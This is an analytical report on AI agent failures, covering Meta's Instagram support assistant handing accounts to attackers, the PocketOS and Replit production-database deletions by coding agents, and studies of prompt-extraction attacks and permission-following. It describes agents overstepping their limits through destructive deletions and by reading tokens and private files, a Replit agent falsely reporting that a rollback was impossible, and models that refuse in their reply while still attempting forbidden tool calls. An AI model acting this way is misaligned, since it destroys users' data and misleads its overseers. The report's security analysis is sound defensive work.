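The same applies to human support staff. People can trick human agents into giving access too, according to Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, cited by Krebs on Security. The Next Web is too generous in maintaining that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, since its own article lists bribing telecom employees among the older ways of stealing accounts. A tool that blocks any address change lacking recorded proof guards against a bribed or careless employee as well as a compliant model.

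Two-factor authentication, which requires a code or a device as well as the password, kept attackers out of accounts whose owners had turned it on. Instagram's login system enforced it regardless of what the support tool had done earlier. Some outlets, including The Decoder, reported early on that attackers had bypassed it. Engadget corrected its own article on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on such accounts without getting into them. The hackers behind one of the videos also admitted that their method failed against these accounts, and they had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. Wong's secondary account, which reportedly had two-factor authentication, is the main evidence that attackers could bypass it.

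### How many accounts

Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) says the breach began on 17 April 2026 and affected 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta reported 37 affected users there and defined affected users as those whose password someone reset through the support tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered.

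Meta calls the Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the rightful owners. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gave the national figure as "at least 20,225", which turns it into a lower bound. However, Meta's count would leave out any account taken over despite two-factor authentication or in the weeks before 17 April, so the true total could also be higher.

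Isaac and Tan report that about 34,000 accounts were attacked. This larger number may include accounts on which attackers triggered a reset but couldn't log in. If those accounts make up the whole difference between the two figures, two-factor authentication protected almost 14,000 accounts, or about four in ten of those attacked.

Meta's figure averages about 450 accounts a day over the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May. The pace was probably uneven, with a surge at the end as instructions spread. Meta discovered the problem only when the attacks were already becoming public, possibly because each theft looked like a successful recovery in its records. Similarly, the clinic's database log in design A shows only the assistant's account reading a file.

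### A persuaded model or missing software

Meta blames a bug in ordinary software. It told the attorneys general that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that the bug, in "a separate code path", kept the system from comparing the supplied email address with the one on the account. By Meta's explanation, the model was never meant to decide who owned an account. It took requests, and other software was supposed to check them. A web form connected to the same faulty code would have let the same people in.

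Goldin gives the model a larger role in the failure. He compares AI support bots to human staff, eager to help and open to persuasion. If attackers persuaded the model to skip a check it was supposed to make, the takeovers are a clear case of a company using a model's judgement as an access control. Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) suggests a similar reading when it describes a chatbot that had permission to change accounts but that nobody had "taught" to verify the owner. Teaching the model to do this would probably have reduced thefts, but the model would still have decided whether to change an account.

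Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, thought this case hardly qualified. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole recovery process. The Decoder calls it both a prompt injection and a confused deputy, but the second label fits better. A support tool is meant to act on users' requests, so the attackers didn't need to disguise an instruction as data. Their requests were improper only because they had no authority over the accounts involved.

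The published evidence suggests that a missing software check, rather than persuasion of the model, allowed the takeovers. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the request was short and polite, with no argument that might overcome a refusal. Meta also promised to fix the authentication check in Instagram's recovery system and did not mention retraining the model. But Meta has an interest in this explanation, because a bug sounds better than a design decision and placing the bug in a separate code path protects the AI product's reputation. Without the system prompt, the tool's code or the logs, outsiders can't tell whether Meta had also instructed the model to verify ownership.

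Meta could have come to rely on the model without anyone deciding to. The engineers who built the assistant may have assumed that the recovery system checked ownership, while the recovery engineers assumed that any program calling their system had already done so. This is speculation, but it would reconcile Meta's account with the researchers'. It would also be a failure of what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation, because Meta would have added a new route to a sensitive function without an ownership check. Only the model could then have refused a thief, and it would have struggled to identify one because a thief's request for help with a lost account reads much like an owner's.

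### Vendor and deployer in one company

Meta both supplied and deployed the model, so it was less likely to have been unaware that a model's refusals are unreliable than a small business connecting a purchased model to its customer records would be.

Meta had also received a recent warning. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a March report that an in-house AI agent at Meta had exposed sensitive user data to people without authorisation. That incident involved a different system, and in a company of Meta's size, one team's lessons may not reach another. Still, some people at Meta must have known that an agent with broad permissions needs outside checks.

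Commercial pressure is a more plausible explanation, although no public document confirms it. Meta advertised that the assistant typically responded in under five seconds, and had announced a rise of more than 30% in the relative success rate of hacked-account recovery in the US and Canada. Each identity check slows honest users and makes some give up. A measure of completed recoveries would also rise whenever a thief completed one, unless the company could tell thieves from owners.

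Some commentators pointed to Meta's job cuts. Android Authority mentions more than 8,000 layoffs and unconfirmed reports that Instagram's trust and safety division had shrunk by 60%. Hackers had found the flaw by March, so only cuts made before then could help explain why it existed, though later cuts might help explain why Meta took so long to notice it.

### What happened afterwards

Meta cancelled the outstanding reset links, made the owners of all potentially affected accounts authenticate again before they could get back in, and told them to choose new passwords. An intruder could already have read direct messages, contact details and dates of birth, and Meta said it didn't know what information, if any, anyone had accessed. According to the Maine listing, the company notified users on 19 June and offered no identity-theft protection.

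Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. The Decoder reports that Meta's manual review of a disputed account takes days, and a thief may have resold the username by then.

Meta filed breach notices with state attorneys general, as the law in many states requires. No regulator seems to have announced a penalty over the takeovers by early December 2026.

In its letter, Meta promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. In September 2026, Meta still advertised the support assistant on its product page as a way to reset a password "securely" and regain access to an account, with help for logged-out users limited to certain kinds of case in the US and Canada. Much of that text matches the March announcement, so it is weak evidence that the Instagram recovery tool is back in service. Meta doesn't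 explain on the page what proof of ownership the software now requires before a reset.

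## The PocketOS database deletion: written rules and an unrestricted token, 2026

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent working on a routine task deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. The deletion took about nine seconds and, unlike the Instagram takeovers, involved no thieves. Written rules prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions, but it could read a file containing an API token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act on a service. This token allowed its holder to delete anything in the company's hosting account.

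### Friday, 24 April

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its servers and data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He reported that the agent was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes shouldn't reach customers. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a block of storage attached to a service. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the production database, the one customers use, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

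The newest backup PocketOS could access was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April. The restore took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in touch, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Much of the earlier delay happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket, according to Railway's account in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

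Crane's post and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* place the deletion on the Friday. Some other reports give the wrong day. Leib implies that it happened on the Saturday, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is filed under 27 April. Nobody seems to have published the agent's full transcript, so Crane's post is the main evidence for what the agent did before the deletion.

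### Six protections

Crane had, or thought he had, six things between the agent and a lost database.

| Protection | What Crane seems to have expected | What it did | Enforced boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project's written rules | The agent would check before acting | Gave the model text to read | No |
| Cursor's system prompt | The agent would not run destructive commands unasked | Gave the model more text to read | No |
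| Cursor's advertised protections | Cursor would stop commands that could destroy production | Did not stop this one, for reasons nobody has explained | Some are, depending on the settings |
| Token's scope | The token could only add and remove web domains | Allowed every operation in the account | Yes, but far too wide |
| Railway's delete function | Some confirmation or limit would apply | Deleted the volume at once | It checked the token and nothing else |
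| Backups | A copy would survive the loss of the original | Vanished from view with the volume | No, backups only help afterwards |

The project rules included an emphatic instruction never to guess. Cursor's system prompt, as the agent later quoted it, prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Both instructions were text in the same model's input, so a misjudgement that led the model to break one was likely to lead it to break the other. Crane nevertheless described them as two safeguards that failed simultaneously.

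The second rule was also too narrow for the way Crane used it. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to Railway to delete storage isn't a git command. Software that enforced the rule literally would have let the deletion through. No ordinary program could enforce the rule against guessing, and a commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, pointed out that it only works if the model can tell when it is guessing.

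Makers of coding tools don't promise that agents will follow written rules. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls*, in a version from August 2026, calls rules "suggestions, not guarantees". Zed, which makes a competing code editor, tells users that instructing an agent to leave certain files alone is often sufficient.

Crane also argued that he had used the best model on sale, so nobody could tell him to buy a better one. Chandler notes that Opus 4.6 stopped being Anthropic's flagship in mid-April, but the newer model might well have done the same. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the later Claude Opus 5 had confused a production database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Two cases can't establish how often either model errs, but they show that Opus 5 could still make this kind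 of mistake.

### What Cursor's settings could have stopped

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands able to alter or destroy production systems. Cursor's *Agent Security*, in a version from about two weeks after the deletion, doesn't use that phrase. It says that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, warns that the list of pre-approved commands is best-effort, and tells users never to choose the mode that runs everything. A Cursor page from 2025 already described manual approval of sensitive actions as part of the company's primary protection.

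An approval prompt is an enforced boundary in the sense that the command doesn't run until a person clicks, but how much it protects depends on whether that person reads the command. Cursor also offered a sandbox, a restricted space for running commands, which blocked network access by default, so a command confined to it could not have reached Railway.

So on default settings, somebody would have had to approve the deletion. Crane doesn't say whether anyone did, which mode he had chosen or which commands he had pre-approved. This is the largest gap in his case against Cursor. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of bad software, assumes that PocketOS had turned the protections off, which would explain the events but is also a guess.

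Another possibility, which would be worse for Cursor, is that a control it presented as enforced failed. In *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, a thread on Railway's customer forum, document8n relayed a claim that the agent was in plan mode, which Cursor marketed as read-only until the user approves a plan. Crane's post cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in how plan mode enforced its limits. A similar bug may have occurred in April. But the claim that the agent was in plan mode is second-hand, and Crane doesn't make it in his long post, where it would have been his strongest point.

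Cursor has since changed its settings without linking the changes to PocketOS. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a default introduced on 29 May 2026 in which a small model reviews commands that are neither pre-approved nor able to run in the sandbox. This model is a guardrail filter, and Cursor says it can make mistakes. Since 1 October, users have also been able to require approval before the agent reads files outside the project folder. That setting might have stopped the agent from reading the token, but only if the token was stored outside the folder. Accounts differ on this: Railway says the token was on the user's machine, while The Daily WTF assumes it was in the company's code.

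### A token for web domains that could delete databases

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. Crane says he did not know it could also delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had. He complained that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited permissions.

Railway published its reply, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on 28 April. Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token, which cover an account, a workspace (a team's shared projects) or a single project. Outside applications can also act for a user with permissions the user has approved. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

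He also says that the right scope existed, which is only partly true. Railway's *Public API* confirms that a project token works in just one environment, so Crane was wrong to say that nobody could limit a token by environment. But The Daily WTF tried creating tokens and found that even a project token could do anything within its environment. A token for managing production domains could therefore also have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but not delete storage, and Railway's list had none. Customers had asked for something similar before the incident. In a forum thread where mariocodesforfun asked whether Railway offered read-only access, another user said that a read-only token would give some peace of mind when working with AI agents.

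The token check was the only access control that the deletion request had to pass. It worked correctly, as the database's check does in the clinic's design A, but the valid credential allowed too much. PocketOS had separate environments for testing and production, but an account token covers both, so the separation did not restrict a program that had one.

Progress on token scopes since then looks slow. In August 2026, a customer was told in another forum thread, *Project-token permission for service instance configuration mutations*, that some configuration changes still needed a token for the whole workspace. Railway has also introduced access groups, which restrict the projects each team member can see, but it warns that they don't change what a workspace token can reach.

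### Immediate deletion and missing backups

Deleting a volume on Railway's website started a 48-hour wait during which the customer could cancel. Deleting it through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. A Railway staff member confirmed the difference in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Railway had evidently planned for people clicking the wrong button but assumed that any API request with a valid token was intentional.

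Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions. It also now waits before deleting backups, because the original request had removed the backups' records along with the volume, which made the backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane, who had been told none of this, concluded that his backups had been stored in the volume and were gone. Railway doesn't say which copy it used for the recovery.

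His conclusion was reasonable given what Railway had published. Railway's *Backups* still stated in December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Before the incident, tlonny had raised this danger on the forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, worried about wiping production by accident. A later Railway guide explains more clearly that these backups guard against mistakes in the data and that customers need exported copies to survive the loss of a volume.

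The new delay also fails to cover some data loss. In May 2026 a customer accidentally replaced a database volume. According to the reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), deleting a volume starts the 48-hour period, but wiping its contents doesn't.

### Why the "confession" explains little

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In its reply, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this reply as "the agent on the record, in writing", and most of the headlines presented it the same way.

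The agent's answer is predicted text, like everything else the model writes, and by then the model's input contained the rules, the deletion command and a question from an angry user. As The Daily WTF points out, the rules appear in the answer because they were in that input. The model can reread the conversation, but it has no record of the computation that produced the command. If a misread file name or a bug in Cursor had caused the deletion, the agent would probably have given much the same apology when asked the same question. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* both connect the tone to chatbots' tendency to please the user. In September 2026, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* reported on another coding agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes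 and then apologised.

The answer also extends the ban on destructive git commands to the deletion of a volume, on the grounds that this is "far worse than a force push" (an overwrite of shared code). That is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the model produced it only after Crane had asked what went wrong, so it can't show that the model weighed the rule beforehand and ignored it.

The claim about staging may still be true, since it fits the task. Anything the agent wrote before sending the request would be better evidence, particularly text about which environment the volume belonged to. The rules were in the model's input when it wrote the confession, so they were probably there when it sent the request, and they didn't prevent it.

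### Who should have prevented it

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He demanded that destructive operations require a confirmation an agent can't complete by itself, that customers be able to limit tokens by operation, and that backups be stored separately from the data. He also wanted published recovery times, and insisted that system prompts not be the only safety layer because they are "advisory, not enforcing". That is also the difference between a built-in safeguard and an access control.

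He had come to it late, however. He told Leib afterwards that he had thought PocketOS was protected, and in his post he cited the explicit safety rules in the project's configuration as proof of a careful setup. This is closer to mistaking model safeguards for access controls than anything in the surveys, where respondents ticked boxes about "guardrails". But his most damaging mistake was about an actual access control, the token. He thought its permissions were narrow when they were broad, an error that an engineer using no AI tools could also have made.

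The Daily WTF called the incident a PocketOS failure too, because the company had left a powerful key where an agent could find it, hadn't read the documentation on backups, and had apparently stopped making outside copies of its data, which were the source of its three-month-old backup. Several people on Hacker News said they couldn't find a sentence in which Crane accepted any responsibility. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the loss on a decision to give an agent access to production, and Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a token with full permissions.

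By Crane's account, nobody decided or granted any such thing. The agent was meant to work in staging and came across the token. The critics are still right about the result. According to Cursor's documentation, there is no security boundary between the agent and the user's account on the computer. The agent can open any file the developer can, so leaving a token in one gives the agent whatever access the token permits.

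Railway accepted part of the blame by changing its product, but it was less careful about what it promised next. In the title of his reply, Abdelwahab claims that guardrails fix the problem, but Railway's Guardrails feature then had only two policies, which restricted public web addresses and network connections, not deletion. He also claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" through Railway's dedicated connection for agents, because the connection offers only a fixed set of tools. A fixed set does limit what an agent can do, but the agent can still cause damage if one of the tools is destructive and it uses that tool on the wrong project.

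Cursor and Anthropic seem to have said nothing publicly about the case. Leib asked both for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither Leib nor Live Science reported an answer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted the silence after Railway had published its reply. Without Cursor's logs, it is unclear whether a person approved the command.

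### Replit's code freeze

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, had suffered a similar loss while trying out the AI agent of Replit, a company that lets people build applications by describing them. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that Lemkin had declared.

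In ordinary software work, a freeze is a period when nobody changes the live system. A team can enforce one by locking the code and withdrawing permission to release new versions. Lemkin's freeze appears to have been only a written instruction to the agent, which kept its connection to the live database and its permission to alter it. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce the freeze.

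Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable on X and announced that Replit was automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also promised a planning and chat mode in which the agent would not change the code, and a patch to make the agent consult Replit's documentation. The patch steers the model and may well reduce errors. The database separation is an enforced boundary, provided that an agent working in development has no credentials for the production database.

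The case gives another reason to distrust what agents report about themselves. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database by rolling back to an earlier state, but he tried it and it worked.

### Which single change would have prevented the loss

Without credentials for the live database, Replit's agent could probably have deleted only test data when it ignored the freeze. PocketOS already had a separate staging environment but still lost its production data. Separate environments protect production data only if they have separate credentials and the agent cannot read the production ones.

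PocketOS could have made such a change itself by keeping the domain token off the machine where the agent worked. The deletion request would then have failed unless the agent had found another credential. A token without permission to delete storage would have been safer, because it could not harm a database even if misused, but only Railway could have provided one.

Crane's preferred remedy was a confirmation step, but commenters on Hacker News objected that an agent trying to finish its task would simply send the confirmation. One called the fault "a privilege issue, not an execution issue". Crane had anticipated this objection and asked for approval through a separate channel, such as a text message. That would work if the agent couldn't read the messages, but it would also interrupt every legitimate script that deletes temporary storage. Some cloud providers offer a compromise called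 deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion of a particular database until someone switches it off. It only works if the agent lacks permission to switch it off.

Railway's introduction of a 48-hour delay was probably the best single change for preventing the loss, as opposed to the deletion. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the delay would have left him ample time to cancel. It doesn't depend on anyone predicting which token an agent will find, and it also protects customers from their own mistakes. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, took the same view after a Claude Code agent destroyed its database in March 2026. Chandler reports that Grigorev added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, and that none of his preventive measures altered the agent.

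Other companies have also moved towards reversible actions. The Information reported that Rubrik, the data security company, was testing a way to undo agents' actions. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) introduced commands that restore an earlier version of a database as a separate copy, leaving the original in place, and advertises them for both agents and people.

An undo feature helps only if the action is reversible and somebody notices in time. A deleted reservation can be restored from a backup. But if the agent had used the same token to copy the rental firms' customer records to an outside server, Railway's 48-hour delay would not have helped. Only a narrower token, or one kept out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the copying.

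## Experiments in which a model is told to guard data

PocketOS and Replit's customer lost data after agents broke written rules, but two incidents are too few to establish how often models do this. Researchers have tried to measure the rate by giving a model a secret to keep or a list of permissions to apply, then counting its mistakes. Most of these experiments deliberately leave out the access control that a careful deployer would add, so the failure rates apply to the model and its instructions, not to a well-built system.

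### Secrets in the system prompt

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three credentials into a model's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them. The researchers work at the University of Michigan and at Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacking model wrote ten prompts a round and carried the five most successful into the next, for up to 500 rounds. A program scored every reply from 0 to 1 by searching it for the credentials (0.30 each), the assistant's name and phrases from the system prompt.

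The table shows when each defence first reached a score of 0.9, roughly equivalent to losing all three credentials. A ninth version, with no defence, failed within the first 25 rounds.

| Defence | How it works | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Input screening | Fixed patterns and a second model check each message | 39 |
| Security rules | The prompt forbids revealing credentials | 49 |
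| Marked user text | Labels tell the model to treat the message as data | 84 |
| Ranked instructions | The prompt places its own rules above the user's | 247 |
| Repeated rules | Security rules stand at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output check | Ordinary code blocks replies that contain text from the prompt | Not in 500 |
| All of these together | | Not in 500 |
| All except the output check | | Not in 500 |

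The last row is an exception to Deep and colleagues' conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. With everything except the output check in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, and the highest score was 0.10, too low to include a credential. Combining the weaker defences worked much better than using any one of them. The combination might eventually have failed too, because the defences that broke had also leaked only fragments for most of their runs before failing almost completely in a single round.

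The output check leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks by the paper's count, though the paper also describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. But the check blocked replies that contained text from the prompt, and the scoring program looked for much the same text, so the experiment could hardly have recorded a leak. The researchers acknowledge that a reworded or encoded credential would have escaped both programs. They also saw attacks that revealed something about a secret through changes in the model's refusals, without the secret appearing in a reply.

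Exact matching can miss leaked secrets. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers told eight commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to protect a number while answering harmless questions about other things. They reconstructed secrets from those answers, including full US Social Security numbers held by an agent that resembled a commercial product. A search for the exact number would probably have found nothing to block.

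The output check also had access to the secret, an advantage few deployers have. In the clinic, the same blood test may be secret from one patient but not another, and a program that could determine which patients may see it could simply withhold the record before the model read it. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for assistants that serve several users, compares every outgoing reply with a store of protected values and replaces any reply that matches. This works better for passwords and account numbers than for a diagnosis, which the model can express in many ways.

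The experiment gives good evidence that instructions to the model are unreliable, and weaker evidence that output checks solve the problem. Swept AI has an interest in alarming readers, since the paper advises companies to keep sensitive AI systems away from the public until "tools like Swept AI" have verified the defences. But the paper also advises deployers to keep secrets out of prompts, which costs nothing and makes the output check unnecessary for credentials.

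Changing the model doesn't reliably prevent leaks. Deep and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with only the vendors' default safeguards, and all three leaked every credential. GPT-5.4 and Gemini took 10 rounds to reach their highest score, while Claude took 300. The researchers attributed this to Claude's greater resistance, but each model was attacking a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer because it was a weaker attacker.

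*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) paired every attacker with every defender. When the task was to protect a secret, Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. When the attacker instead claimed an authority it didn't have, Opus failed in none of 60 and Gemini in 26. A deployer who chose a model based on one of these tests could end up with the worst model for the other. Models were still leaking secrets in November 2026, when *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* reported on a study in which agents tried to capture hidden strings.

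### Applying a list of permissions

An access control usually has to show a record to some people and withhold it from others, which is harder than keeping one secret from everybody. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested four fairly small models, including GPT-4o mini, on the harder task. They defined four roles for each of 233 databases, from one that could read everything to one that could read very little. The model received a role's permissions, a description of the database and a question. It had to write a database query if the role allowed one, and otherwise reply "Access Denied".

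A model can fail at this in two ways, by answering when it should refuse and by refusing when it should answer. Recall (*R*) is the share of unauthorised requests that the model refused. Precision (*P*) is the share of its refusals that were justified. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

On the easier set of databases, GPT-4o mini working from instructions alone let through 29% of the requests it should have refused (a recall of 0.71). Adding a second step, in which a model checked the query against the permissions, cut this to 14%. On the harder set, the two-step version let through only 5% of these requests, but more than a fifth of its refusals were wrong.

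Scores fell as the permission policies grew longer. On the harder databases, GPT-4o mini's F1 dropped from 0.81 with short policies to 0.63 with long ones, and from 0.90 to 0.69 with the checking step. Klisura and colleagues cite an earlier test of company permissions in which even GPT-4.1, a stronger model, struggled to follow several interacting rules. Training a model on the task helped only with databases like those used in training. A version of Mistral 7B trained on the easier databases scored 0.93 on similar ones and 0.66 on the harder set.

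The researchers marked the models' answers with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns each question needed with those the role could see. The program handled long policies without difficulty. It started from a correct query, which a deployed system wouldn't have, but a deployer can similarly have the model write the query and the database reject it if the role lacks permission. The researchers had converted the databases to PostgreSQL, which can enforce such permissions itself.

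*CRMArena-Pro*, a Salesforce study by Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), tested how models handle requests for confidential information when they have been given no rule about it. Simulated users asked nine models for other customers' details, internal figures and unpublished company procedures. With the standard system prompt, the models refused between 0% and 3% of these requests. A deployer who relied on a model's training to recognise confidential information would have had almost no protection.

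The researchers then added explicit instructions to decline such requests. In single exchanges, refusals rose to 63% for GPT-4o mini, the best result, but only to 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2% for Llama 4 Maverick. The instructions were less effective in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini refused only 48% of the confidential requests. Huang and colleagues report that the instructions also made the models less useful, which they measured on two customer-service tasks. In single exchanges, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, of the nine models, lost more than one percentage point (2.7 and 5.7 respectively). In longer conversations seven of the nine did worse, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 26.1% to 15.1%.

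Later benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) don't repeat this comparison on newer models. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), sixteen systems completed 64% to 84% of 555 business tasks while meeting each task's policy requirements, but those requirements cover much more than confidentiality. *MuPPET* (2026) tested assistants in group conversations, and every model leaked private details in a substantial share of cases. The strongest commercial models did best, and small open models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. A company that runs a small model on its own premises to keep data from a vendor may therefore increase the risk that the model reveals the data to the wrong employee.

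*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes two tasks in which a customer asks for an internal risk score. In one, staff messages say the score must stay internal, and in the other they say the company now shares it with customers. A model that has only learned to withhold anything sensitive fails the second task. However, if a staff message can change what the model discloses, so can a forged one, and greater accuracy wouldn't fix that. By contrast, only someone with the right to edit a permission table can change an entry in it.

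### Refusing in words while making the call

Vendors have mostly trained and tested refusals in text replies. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether those refusals carry over to tool calls. In February 2026 they gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance, education and law, and sent requests for data or actions that the user had no right to. Most used known techniques for getting past refusals. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call, under three versions of the system prompt.

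| Model | Neutral prompt | With safety rules | Encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

Written safety rules helped every model. However, Claude led mostly because it made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with that prompt in which a model did use a tool, only 11% to 24% stayed free of forbidden calls, and Claude was no longer far ahead. DeepSeek's results improved when the prompt encouraged tool use, also because it used tools less. It is unclear why it did so.

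In 219 (about 5%) of the runs with safety rules, the model attempted a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final reply. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals were accompanied by an attempted forbidden call. Anyone reading only the replies would have thought the model had turned those requests down.

Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. The study judged the last message, after all the tool calls, and counted it as a refusal only if it contained none of the planted personal data. A model could therefore have looked up a record and then declined to show it. In the clinic, that would be an improper lookup but not a disclosure to the user. But if the tool sends a file or deletes a database, a refusal written afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm.

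Cartagena and Teixeira also ran the tests with ordinary code that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without this code, although the study could have missed a change of less than about ten percentage points. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply fell by between 6 percentage points (Claude) and 31 points (GLM).

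In one run, Claude's reasoning text identified an attempt to manipulate it and stated that it should not help to bypass security. The model then requested four live credentials anyway, on the grounds that the tools had "their own access controls built in". In that run they did, and the code blocked the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded. If a deployer leaves access decisions to the model, the model may in turn leave them to the tools, much as two teams at Meta may each have assumed that the other's software checked who owned an account.

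Later studies found the same gap in other models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 2,304 prompts. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools. With safety rules in the prompt, the range was 3% to 39%. The requests given to models with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may account for part of the difference. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separated these effects and found that refusals fell when tools were merely available, and fell further when the prompt asked the model to act.

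Refusals in text seem to carry over to tool calls in part, and to different degrees in different models, so the subtitle of *Mind the GAP* is too strong in saying that text safety "does not transfer". Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested seven small open models with a tool that fetches web pages. A written refusal accompanied about a third of the harmful calls. But when the researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, harmful calls also fell in the models that kept using the tool normally for harmless requests. The test used harmful topics rather than another person's data, so it is weak evidence of how well models apply permissions.

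### Newer models

The follow-up studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for four newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there. No access control stops the agent from posting, so the test measures whether it respects the limits of the request.

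The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The best combination of model, settings and agent software overstepped in 10.5% and the worst in 26.6%. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference (19.3% with little reasoning, 19.1% with more). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in their material (17.6%), so a deployer who prepares only for attackers would miss much of the problem. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a target figure in its workspace, and the agent searched the home directory and read a private finance file. PocketOS's agent found its token in much the same way.

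These percentages don't measure the rate in everyday work, because the researchers built the tasks around known failures. Some of the forbidden actions were trivial, such as adding a reaction to the user's own code submission, and in some tasks the agent had to infer the limit from the wording of the request. The researchers used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge the runs but didn't test it as an agent.

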